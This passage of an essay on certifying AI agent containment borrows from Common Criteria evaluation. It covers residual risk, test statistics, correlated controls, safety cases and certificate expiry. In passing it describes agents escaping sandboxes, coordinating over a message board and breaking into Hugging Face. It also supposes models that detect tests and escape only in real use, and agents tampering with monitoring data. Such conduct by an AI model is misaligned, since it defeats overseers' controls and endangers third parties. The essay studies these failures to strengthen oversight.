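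The objection about alerts is harder to answer, because people can ignore a document as easily as an alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which suggests that better detection would have helped more than better documentation. But on 27 June detection worked, and the on-call staff let the test continue. They had to decide under pressure whether agents using a message board to communicate was serious enough to interrupt the work.

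A good statement of assumptions specifies in advance what to do if an assumption fails. It might read: "Runs cannot exchange information. If they do, the containment claim is void and the on-call engineer stops every run." The engineer would then only have had to check the alert against that statement. OpenAI might still have overruled the engineer, but someone would have had to do so knowing that the containment claim was void, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

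## Residual risk: what remains and how to state it

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. An agent that its developer describes as contained can still cause a loss in four ways:

- The controls fail against a threat that the claim covers.
- An assumption is false, as when Irregular's test machines turned out to have internet access.
- An excluded threat occurs.
- The evaluation was wrong, and the controls were weaker than the evaluators concluded.

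A developer who reports only how well the controls did in tests leaves readers to guess about false assumptions, excluded threats and evaluators' mistakes.

### What the security target shows and what it leaves to the buyer

A security target contains something about all four, but no probabilities. The evaluators' overall verdict is simply a pass or a fail.

| Source of loss | What the security target shows | What the buyer must find out |
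|---|---|---|
| The controls fail against a covered threat | The threats, the requirements that counter them and the strength of attacker assumed | How likely a failure is |
| An assumption is false | The assumptions and the customer's duties | Whether the assumptions hold on site, and how often they lapse |
| An excluded threat occurs | The attack-potential level, as a code, and any other exclusions the author chose to state | Which threats are missing, and how likely they are |
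| The evaluation was wrong | How deeply the laboratory looked, as an assurance level | How often such evaluations miss serious flaws |

Evaluators do keep a more detailed record of residual vulnerabilities, the known flaws beyond the assumed attacker's reach. For each flaw, the Common Criteria manual requires them to report how they learned of it and which requirement it breaks. They must also report the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack would need, and the points assigned to each of these factors. A buyer could use those points to work out which flaws a new AI model has brought within reach, but the report goes to the certification body.

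The record is also incomplete. Evaluators do not have to test for flaws beyond the claimed strength of attacker, so they report only those they happen to find. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), from CSEC, the Swedish certification body for IT security, narrows the duty further to flaws in the next band of attack potential, because evaluators would seldom recognise harder ones. For a product that claims AVA_VAN.3, the next band is Moderate. Swedish evaluators could therefore leave out the two specialists' attack on a virtual machine, which was in the High band, even though a capable agent might bring it down to Basic.

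CSEC also says evaluators should search public databases for known flaws in some components outside the target, such as bundled components that customers cannot easily replace. This gives the buyer a little evidence about the common assumption that the surrounding software is sound.

### A bound on the chance of loss

A developer can combine these parts with simple arithmetic. Every loss happens while all the assumptions hold and only covered threats are present, or while at least one assumption is false, or when an excluded threat occurs. The chance of a loss therefore cannot exceed the chances of these three cases added together. And the chance of a loss while an assumption is false cannot exceed the chance that an assumption is false, whatever the agent does next. The result is a bound:

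*chance of loss ≤ chance of loss with all assumptions true and the threat covered + chance that any assumption fails + chance that an excluded threat occurs*

Suppose that in a given year the controls have a 0.1% chance of failing against a covered threat, each of the claim's five assumptions has a 1% chance of failing, and an excluded threat has a 0.5% chance of occurring. The chance that any assumption fails is at most 5% (4.9% if they fail independently), so the residual risk is at most 5.6%, and control failure accounts for less than a fiftieth of that bound.

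If the developer makes the controls ten times more reliable, the bound falls only to 5.51%. If the developer instead enforces one of the assumptions in software, using a mechanism with a 0.1% chance of failing, the bound falls to 4.7%. This conclusion does not require precise figures. Even if each assumption's true failure rate were a tenth of the estimate, the five together would contribute 0.5%, still five times as much as the controls.

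An evaluation error enters the calculation differently because it means the 0.1% figure is wrong. If there is a 2% chance that the evaluators missed a flaw serious enough to make that figure worthless, the developer should add 2 percentage points to the bound, bringing it to 7.6%.

The bound does not require the assumptions to fail independently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call this kind of calculation the "sum of doubts" and note that it applies to correlated claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, mistakenly list independence among its assumptions. The sum is exact when no two failures occur together, and it overestimates the risk when failures tend to occur together.

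It is also too cautious because a false assumption does not always lead to a loss. If a stray credential leads to a loss only one time in ten, that assumption contributes 0.1% rather than 1%. A developer may use the lower figure if there is evidence for it, but the evidence needs to be good when an adversary is searching for openings. In ExploitGym, thousands of agents had access to the same credential, and only some of them needed to discover that they could use it to leave messages.

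### What tests without failures can support

The estimated rate of control failure usually comes from tests. Suppose a developer runs an agent 300 times in a sandbox and sees no escape. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of an escape, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same bound.

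At 10,000 runs a day, an escape rate of 1% means 100 escapes a day. The developer cannot rule out that rate from the tests, though the tests do not show that the agent escapes that often. To lower the bound to one escape a day, the developer needs about 30,000 clean runs. Lowering it to one a year takes about 11 million, or three years of operation at 10,000 runs a day.

After *n* hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the best estimate is a chance of about 50% that the next *n* hours will also be free of failures (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*). By the same reasoning, the developer with 300 clean tests has about an even chance of getting through the next 300 runs without an escape. At 10,000 runs a day, those 300 runs take 43 minutes, and the chance of a full day without an escape is about 3%.

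Aviation faced this difficulty long ago. A catastrophic failure must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support that. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, authorities can certify aircraft because they have justified confidence in the design before the tests begin. An engineer who is already 95% sure that the software has no critical faults can treat *n* hours without failure as support for about 10 × *n* more. At first, the authorities need only enough assurance for the first few aircraft and the first few months, not for the whole life of the fleet. They can then add operating experience to the evidence.

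An agent developer can borrow both ideas, within limits. Prior confidence has to come from what Bloomfield and Rushby call "near-complete understanding" of how the system works. Engineers can have that for a small sandbox or a network filter, but nobody has it for a large AI model, which is another reason to base a containment claim on the sandbox. The developer can also start with 100 runs a day and increase the number as clean runs accumulate. This works only if the operators would notice an escape and an early escape would do little harm. The developer would also have to restart the count when switching to a more capable model.

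The runs must also be independent. The 300 runs might consist of 30 batches of ten, where runs in the same batch tend to succeed or fail together because they share a package cache. The developer then has something closer to 30 tests, and the bound is nearly 10% per batch.

**An agent that behaves differently when tested** makes the bound invalid, because the calculation treats the test runs as a fair sample of later runs. Suppose a model can recognise a test and never tries to escape during one, but escapes in 2% of real runs. It would pass 300 tests, or 3 million, and then escape 200 times a day if it ran 10,000 times a day. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem and would make the developer more confident in a false figure.

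A better approach is to have human testers, or a model instructed to break out, attack the sandbox. The result then depends less on what the agent would choose to do, although it still depends on the testers' skill and, if a model is used, on whether it makes a real effort. The developer can also look for attempted escapes in real runs, which avoids the question of whether a test represents real use.

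### Why layers do not simply multiply

Developers often respond to such figures by adding another control. If a sandbox fails to stop 1 harmful attempt in 100 and a monitor misses 1 in 100, the two together let through 1 in 10,000 only if their failures are independent.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each control's failures have a shared cause, such as an administrator password that disables both. The shared cause then defeats both controls in 1 attempt in 1,000. Each control also fails independently in about 9 attempts in 1,000, and these failures coincide in about 8 in 100,000. In total, about 1 attempt in 900 gets through, roughly ten times as many as simple multiplication gives. Making the independent failures rarer would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total. If the controls shared all their causes of failure, the second control would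 add no protection and 1 attempt in 100 would get through.

Bloomfield and Rushby work through the same problem for evidence. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in a claim because of testing, and 90% confident because of a separate analysis of the code. If the two are independent, the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, which gives 99.5% confidence. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough, the result falls to 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the calculation counts confidence in the claim as zero if the methods are not different enough. The uncertainty is greater with weaker evidence. Two arguments that each give 49% confidence give 74% together if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap.

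Controls on agents probably share several causes of failure, such as the package server in ExploitGym. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may be misled by the same explanation. Two alarms that go to the same on-call engineer both depend on that engineer's judgement.

An adversary can also make failures coincide. The "1 in 100" figure is an average over the testers' attempts, but an agent searching for a way out does not choose its attempts at random. Once it finds one that passes both controls, it can repeat that attempt, and the average no longer applies. A developer who multiplies miss rates should therefore list what the controls share and give the result with and without assuming independence.

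### The dispute over numbers

People disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probabilities in this arithmetic well enough to use them, and the dispute is largely about safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for the setting in which people will use it. A containment claim with its evidence could form part of one. Readers of a safety case want to know how far to trust its conclusion, which is a separate question from how large the risk is. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine come true 19 times in 20, the 95% measures how reliable those predictions are, not the weather itself.

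Bloomfield and Rushby give a historical example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, people understood a "fair chance" of success differently, which contributed to the failure, and a number would have been clearer. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers were seriously concerned about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

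In Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, assessors examine the argument before the numbers. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto that introduced it, observed that existing safety cases had worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Assessors first check that the conclusion follows from the evidence. They then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, such as "the monitor has never faced a model this capable". The developer must refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to address it, or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to consider how many minor doubts have accumulated, since hundreds of harmless-looking warnings are worse than tens.

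Assessors can put a number on their confidence in each piece of evidence and combine these numbers into an estimate for the main claim, but Bloomfield and Rushby warned in 2024 that the absolute values "carry little significance". The calculation is mainly useful for comparing arguments and finding where more work would be worthwhile. Even then it can mislead, because deleting part of an argument also removes the doubts about that part and raises the total. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their two original formulas for general use, and in 2025 they replaced them with a set of formulas that depend on how the parts of an argument support one another.

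Barrett and colleagues tested the original formulas on one claim from a published AI safety case about cyberattacks, that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and shut the AI down within one more. With the evidence for each step and the conditions attached to them, the claim had seven components. Using illustrative confidence levels of 60% to 90%, multiplication gave an overall confidence of about 17%, and the sum of doubts gave zero. To reach 95% overall, each component needed about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence, and a full safety case has many more components.

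To get more reproducible estimates, they tried an AI version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts after seeing one another's. They replaced the experts with a panel of fifty instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small model. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the panel's combined answers were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then estimated the probability of eight defeaters for the cyberattack case. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, for models scheming and getting around the developers' fine-tuning, was 19%. Repeating the exercise ten times changed each figure by only a few percentage points.

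Such consistency shows that the method is repeatable but doesn't show that it is accurate. Fifty copies of one model share its training and its blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, just as two similar controls are a weak defence. Nobody has a record of past cases to check the 19% against.

Barrett and colleagues also identify a difficulty that affects qualitative methods just as much. Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from each residual doubt before accepting it. A developer who cannot predict new kinds of attack may rely on monitoring to catch them. This leaves a residual doubt about whether the monitoring would recognise them, and assessing that doubt requires the knowledge the developer lacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to limit and recover from unforeseen harm. They also propose a category of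 doubt for conditions outside the developer's control, because the existing categories concern the argument itself. The earlier calculation supports this addition, since failed assumptions about the surroundings accounted for most of the total.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a middle course called "Baconian probability", which is the number of resolved defeaters (doubts about the case) out of the total. A developer who has resolved nine of twelve would write 9|12. This avoids false precision and prompts readers to ask about the other three. But the count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, so it is useful only alongside the list of defeaters.

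The best case for numbers concerns things that somebody can count. A developer can record how many test runs ended in an escape, how often the hourly scan found a stray credential, and how long staff took to acknowledge each alert. These figures belong in the statement of residual risk, with the number of observations behind them. A probability that a model will scheme has no such basis, and a written doubt describes the state of knowledge better. If the developer wants a total, it should appear beside the doubts, with a note of which terms are guesses. An entry might read:

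> In 2,000 hourly scans, we found two credentials that the agent should not have been able to read. We saw no escapes in 300 tests, which supports an upper limit of 1% on the chance of escape per run, but not a smaller limit. We do not know whether the model can recognise our tests, and neither figure accounts for that uncertainty.

### Who may accept the risk

Under the Common Criteria, someone other than the evaluator must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not cover accreditation, in which an authority permits a product to operate in its full environment, but the evaluation is one input to that decision. Under the standard, asset owners should be able to defend their decision to accept a risk by showing that the controls would counter the threats and work correctly.

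This arrangement suits a company that buys a firewall to protect its own files, but it fits poorly when an agent can harm strangers. By running ExploitGym with a route to the internet, OpenAI in effect accepted a risk to Hugging Face's servers. If owners decide which risks to their own assets to accept, that decision belonged to Hugging Face, which had no chance to make it.

Developers cannot consult everyone whom an agent with internet access might reach, and a developer might reply that every business imposes small risks on strangers, just as a delivery company does not ask each pedestrian for permission. But the delivery company does not decide alone how much danger pedestrians should tolerate. Lawmakers set conditions on the pedestrians' behalf, requiring drivers to have licences, obey speed limits and carry insurance.

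In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party typically reviews it, and a decision-maker such as the board of directors or a regulator receives it. For risks to third parties, it matters whether that decision-maker is a board or a regulator. A board answers for the company and can accept the company's own losses, but Buhl and colleagues exclude those losses, whether legal, financial or reputational, from what they mean by risks to society.

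Their sample safety case shows how demanding a public threshold could be. It requires the probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million a year. If a claim rested on five assumptions and the failure of any one could lead to such an event, each would have to fail less than once in 50 million years. No log of hourly scans could support a rate that low, so the developer would have to show that a failed assumption almost never leads to disaster, for example because the agent has no access to anything that could cause one.

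The authority to accept a risk should therefore depend on who would bear the loss. The developer's board can accept risks to the developer's own systems. Customers can accept risks to theirs, provided they have seen the assumptions, the exclusions and the recorded doubts. A regulator, or another body that can legitimately act for the people affected, should decide whether to accept risks to the public.

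Where no such body exists, the board's signature does not replace their consent. The developer can still reduce the risk to strangers, for instance by cutting the internet connection so that a failed control damages only the developer's own machines. For the remaining risk, the developer should publish the threshold it used, have an outsider review the case, and name the person who accepted the risk. It should also commit in advance to compensating anyone the agent harms and to warning them promptly, which OpenAI did not do in the Medicare case.

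## What an evaluation establishes, and for how long

Anyone who accepts a residual risk relies on somebody's evaluation of the controls. A Common Criteria evaluation produces assurance. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), a procedure from the board that develops the standard, describes this as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security objectives. High assurance does not imply strong protection. A locksmith who takes a cheap bicycle lock apart and attacks fifty copies might establish beyond doubt that it delays a thief for ten seconds. A lock that nobody has examined might delay the thief for an hour, but the buyer has less assurance about it.

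### What the evaluator sees and does at each level

The Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, and each adds to the one below it.

| Level | What the evaluator also sees | What the evaluator also does |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | The product as sold, its manuals and a basic description of its interfaces | Tests the product against the description and searches public sources for known flaws |
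| EAL2, structurally tested | A basic design and the developer's test results | Repeats a sample of the developer's tests and looks for weaknesses in the design |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | A fuller design, an analysis of what the tests cover, and the developer's workplace security rules | Checks the coverage, and whether somebody could tamper with the product during development |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A complete interface specification, a design divided into modules, and source code | Examines part of the code and uses it in the search for weaknesses |
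| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Design documents in a notation with fixed rules, such as state diagrams | Checks that the code is well structured and considers stronger attackers |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies, and a map from the design to all the code | Checks that the design is layered and simple, and considers stronger attackers again |
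| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification and high-level design | Checks that the two correspond, and confirms all the developer's test results |

A laboratory can complete an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help, and the security target may be short and list no threats or assumptions. EAL4 is probably the highest level a vendor can afford to reach with an existing product line. Vendors who want EAL5 usually have to plan for it from the start, and EAL7 is practical only for products with a very narrow security function. Even at EAL7, the formal mathematics stops at the high-level design, whereas seL4's proofs extend to the C code.

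Shapiro's point about Windows 2000, that a grade means little without the requirements behind it, applies even to EAL7, the highest grade in the standard. Suppose a vendor sells a recorder that logs an agent's tool calls, and the only requirement in its security target is that every entry carries the correct time. The recorder is small enough to specify mathematically, so a laboratory could evaluate it at EAL7 and establish that even a highly capable attacker cannot falsify the time. A sandbox evaluated at EAL2 that stops an agent from deleting the customer database would still be far more useful.

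### From levels to prescribed tests

An EAL4 grade does not specify which security functions a firewall must have, so two firewalls with that grade may have passed different tests of different functions. Two laboratories may also test the same firewall differently. Many government schemes therefore moved to protection profiles with prescribed tests, which were meant to make results comparable and evaluations quicker. The US scheme now accepts only products that conform exactly to an approved profile.

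For network devices, the ND iTC publishes a supporting document that laboratories must follow. In a prescribed test, the evaluator might enter wrong passwords up to the permitted limit and then confirm that the correct password no longer works. The standard still includes the evaluation assurance levels, and iTeh's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry for the latest edition, lists all seven.

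The move also changed which certificates other countries recognise. Governments that belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's certificates, which spares vendors a second evaluation. Since 2014 the arrangement has covered evidence up to EAL4 for products that follow a profile written by an approved international community, and up to EAL2 for all others. A government that recognises a certificate accepts that the laboratory did its work properly, but not that the assumptions hold on its own networks.

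Prescribed tests would help customers compare agent sandboxes. But published tests may appear in a model's training data, so a profile for agents would need some tests that stay secret or change between evaluations.

### Which evidence an agent developer can supply

Most of an agent system is ordinary software, and evaluators can treat it accordingly. The model is the exception.

| Kind of evidence | For the sandbox, scaffold and filters | For the trained model |
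|---|---|---|
| Interface specification | The permitted calls and the correct result of each | The format of inputs and outputs, with no correct output defined for most inputs |
| Design documents | What each module does and how it enforces a requirement | The network's layers and the training method, which do not explain particular decisions |
| Code | Readable source code | Weights, which evaluators can copy but cannot read as instructions |
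| Configuration records | Versions, settings and permissions | A digital fingerprint of the weights, plus the model's instructions and settings |
| Functional tests | Tests for every requirement | Samples of behaviour, with no list of functions to cover |
| Penetration tests | Attempts to break out | Attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Site visits | Who can change the code | Who can change the weights, training data and test results |

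Configuration records, penetration tests and site visits carry over fairly well from the Common Criteria to AI agent containment. Configuration records are harder for a company that rents a model, because the provider may give it only a model name and no way to check whether the weights have changed since last week.

A trained model has no real counterpart to the interface specification, the design and the code. From EAL2 upwards, evaluators compare a product with increasingly detailed descriptions of how it should work, and trace each description to the next. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but nobody writes the rules the model follows. A developer can publish a document about how the model should behave, but an evaluator cannot trace a sentence in it to the weights that implement it. Evaluators therefore cannot say what share of the model's behaviour their tests cover.

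The evidence for a model thus resembles an EAL1 evaluation with a very large number of tests. Unlike an EAL1 laboratory, evaluators may also study the training data, the model's written reasoning and some of its internal representations. This evidence can reveal problems, but neither it nor more testing provides a specification.

Outside evaluators have already made something like a site visit. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had extensive internal access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. This secrecy is not unusual, since Common Criteria laboratories also see confidential material that buyers never do. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and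 a containment evaluator should ask for the same right.

The Common Criteria also warns that certifying two components separately gives no formal assurance about how they interact. It has separate packages for evaluating combinations, but these cover attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic potential because the available design information is limited. A company that puts one vendor's model into another vendor's sandbox has the same problem and should test the combination.

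### A certificate covers one version on one date

GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, tells government bodies that the assurance from an evaluation applies as of the date of its results. A later patch removes a known flaw but produces a version that nobody has evaluated. GCSB forbids agencies to patch high-assurance products without its specific direction.

Assurance continuity is the Common Criteria's answer to such changes. The Common Criteria portal dates the current version of the procedure to February 2024. The 2021 version had three routes:

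| Route | When it applies | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | A change has little or no effect on assurance | The developer analyses the change, and the certification body reviews the analysis |
| Re-evaluation | A change has a major effect, or the developer chooses not to argue otherwise | An evaluator tests the new version, reusing earlier results that still apply |
| Re-assessment | The product is the same but attackers have improved | The original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis |

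Maintenance normally lasts up to two years from certification, and CCDB states that it gives no assurance against attack methods discovered since certification. Re-assessment, which is voluntary, covers new attack methods but keeps the original security target, so it cannot add a threat missing from that target. If the product fails re-assessment and the sponsor publishes the report, the certificate keeps its original validity and the lower level of resistance becomes public. If the sponsor keeps the report private, the certificate moves to the archive.

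Certificates also have an expiry date, which buyers can easily misread. CCRA's *Certificate Validity* (2021) sets a default of five years, but this "administrative validity" governs how long a product stays on the public list and does not indicate its resistance to attack. Under the EU's Common Criteria scheme (EUCC), which has applied since February 2025, certification bodies set a period for each product and need the national authority's approval to exceed five years. In Japan, IPA renews a certificate for another five years after a positive, published re-assessment, with no limit on the number of renewals.

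An agent may change every week. A developer might add a browser tool on Monday, give the agent write access to a second repository on Wednesday and switch to a new model on Friday. New models are released often enough to make this possible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added five models to its list in the eleven weeks to 8 May 2026, and the list does not cover every release.

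Under CCDB's guidelines, adding the browser tool would probably be a major change, because it would need new functional requirements. Switching to the new model might count as minor. If the developer has drawn the evaluation boundary around the sandbox and scaffold, the model is part of the environment, where changes are usually minor if the interface stays the same. Rewriting the threat description to mention a more capable model would probably be minor too, unless it raised the level of attacker the system is claimed to resist. A certification body could still insist on a re-evaluation. But read literally, the guidelines could allow a much stronger adversary into the sandbox as a minor change, the only route that doesn't take improvements in attack into account. An agent developer should treat every new model as grounds for at least a re-assessment.

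### What a doubling time implies for an exclusion

The exclusions most exposed to time are those that depend on attackers' lack of skill. The best available measure of the pace is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a human expert needs) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. After *t* months at that rate, the horizon has grown by a factor of

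*2^(t / 3.6)*

This comes to about tenfold in 12 months (3.3 doublings), 32-fold in 18 months (5 doublings), and about a hundredfold over a two-year maintenance period.

Suppose a developer excludes an attack because it would take one specialist two months, or about 350 working hours. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. Reaching 350 hours would require a 13-fold increase, or 3.7 doublings, which would take a little over 13 months. A developer who writes this exclusion in December 2026 should expect it to lapse around the beginning of 2028, well before a five-year certificate would expire.

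The date is rough, and it could be too late because an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a model that succeeds half the time. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. But attempts are often not independent. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where repetition helps.

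The horizon also measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an attack that they become able to carry out will probably also score fewer points for elapsed time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold longer horizon therefore does not make every attack ten times easier. The individual measurements are also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

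The trend seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A margin of 10% puts growth over a year between about 8-fold and 13-fold. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current rate, that would move the date in the example by about four months.

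A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If attacks on a sandbox resemble that internal work, the developer has more time. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which adds only 18 months if both horizons grow at METR's rate, though Naam argues that the internal ones grow more slowly. Breaking out of a sandbox may also resemble METR's tasks more than office work does, because an agent can easily check whether it has escaped.

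Ability on a particular kind of attack can also jump. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), testers gave models their hardest simulated network, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind AISI's July incident, failed in every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a simulated network differs from a sandbox. Still, a developer who had excluded this kind of attack because GPT-5.6 Sol failed would have lost the basis for that exclusion with a single model release, and could not have predicted when by extending a smooth curve.

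An exclusion based on attackers' skill therefore needs a date as well as a measured level of ability. The arithmetic does not affect exclusions that rest on a physical fact, such as the absence of a network connection.

### Expiry conditions

The simplest remedy is to write into the claim when it ends. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends such triggers for AI safety cases, including model updates, jumps in capability, a change in where people use the system, and new information about threats. Its reviewers warn that without a mechanism of this kind, even a well-built case "degrades silently". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds reassessment at regular intervals, which catches changes that nobody noticed. An expiry condition might read:

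> This claim expires on 31 March 2027. It expires earlier if the model, a tool or a permission changes, if any model we can test completes an attack from the attached list, or if anyone reports an escape from this version of the sandbox. When it expires, runs stop until the head of the platform team signs a new claim.

The doubling time of the best model's horizon helps set how long an evaluation remains valid. Suppose the easiest excluded attack is four times as long as the measured horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would close that gap in 7.2 months. If the true horizon is already 2.3 times the measured one, the gap would close 4.3 months sooner, in about three months.

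Expiry conditions are easy to write but hard to follow. If the claim lapses and the new tests take two weeks, the developer must stop work or run agents without a valid claim. Managers will be tempted to extend the date. The conditions also depend on knowing what capabilities attackers have, and a developer cannot test another company's unreleased model.

### Continuous retesting

Developers can instead keep testing, so that they have fresh evidence whenever something changes, but careful tests take time. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs, which should take a day in theory. In practice, broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and human checks for cheating typically extend one evaluation to at least one to two weeks. An agent that changes weekly would have changed once or twice before the results arrived.

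New tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two human specialists on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. A containment test can avoid that expense, since testers only need to know whether anything got out, and a developer can automate much of the work. But the test places an attacking agent next to the barrier, which is how the incidents of 2026 began. The test should therefore run on a separate copy of the barrier, with nothing valuable or connected to the internet behind it.

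Evaluators can also save time by assessing the developer's procedure for making changes. iTeh's *ISO/IEC TS 9569:2023* (2023), a catalogue entry for a specification on patches, describes how evaluators can examine a vendor's patch management during the first evaluation, so that assurance can continue through later updates. For an agent, they might examine how the developer approves tools and permissions. This approach suits small, frequent changes to ordinary software but works poorly for a new model, because evaluators cannot learn what the model can do from a sound approval procedure.

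Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss small increases in risk that add up over many releases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparisons with the previous version in its pattern for systems that keep changing. If each weekly release raised the risk by 1% without the tests detecting it, the risk would be 68% higher after a year. The developer should therefore also compare each release with the version that evaluators originally examined.

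### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case links the parts of a safety argument to measurements from the running system, so that the argument changes when the measurements do. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Denney and colleagues first presented the idea as a way to maintain assurance throughout a system's life. Cârlan and colleagues applied it to frontier AI in 2024. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes an automotive example, SMIRK, which combines a safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike those the system was trained to handle.

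Each measurement, called a safety performance indicator, is tied to a particular claim and has a threshold. For example, a developer who assumes that an agent can read no stray credentials might start with an estimate of 1 find per 1,000 hourly scans, give that estimate the weight of 1,000 scans, and set the threshold at 0.2%. If 720 scans over the next month find three credentials, the combined estimate becomes 4 finds in 1,720 scans, or 0.23%. This exceeds the threshold, so the assumption and any conclusion that depends on it no longer have adequate support. A fixed document would have kept the original estimate of 0.1% until its next review.

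A developer who uses a dynamic safety case has to build the monitoring, choose thresholds and pay people to respond at any hour. The indicators cover only what somebody decided to measure, so they miss excluded threats. They also can't distinguish a model that has gained the ability to escape but has not yet tried from one that is unable to escape. Dynamic safety cases are therefore much better at tracking assumptions than at detecting new attackers, and the developer still needs expiry conditions for the model.

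The monitoring also becomes part of the barrier. If the agent can write to the scan results, it can keep the estimate below the threshold, so the developer has to store the results where the agent has no access.

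## Certification theatre: the record, the causes and the remedies

Retesting keeps an evaluation up to date, but it helps little if the evaluation was never a serious test. Certification theatre is evaluation that produces a certificate and reassurance without a matching gain in security. Critics have accused the Common Criteria of it since its early years, usually after somebody has broken a certified product.

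One test for certification theatre is whether a clearly worse product would have failed the evaluation. A successful attack on a certified product is not enough to prove theatre. Suppose a laboratory attacks a sandbox for three months, finds four flaws that the vendor then fixes, and misses a fifth. The sandbox is still safer than before. A second laboratory might only check that the vendor's documents have all the required headings, and then issue the same certificate. It would have issued that certificate even for a sandbox with no isolation at all.

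An evaluation can pass that test and still mislead, as with Windows 2000, where the laboratory worked carefully on requirements that suited few buyers. It therefore also matters whether a flaw was within the evaluation's scope. If it was outside, the evaluators did what they had promised, and the blame belongs to whoever chose the scope or advertised the certificate without explaining that scope. If it was inside, the evaluators missed it, and the next question is how hard it was to find.

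### The payment terminals

British shoppers pay by putting a bank card into a terminal and typing a PIN. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, bought online for under $20 each. In both, the card's details and the PIN passed unencrypted along a line that the researchers could tap with a bent paperclip or a needle, which gave them enough to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card. They repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the shop owner's consent.

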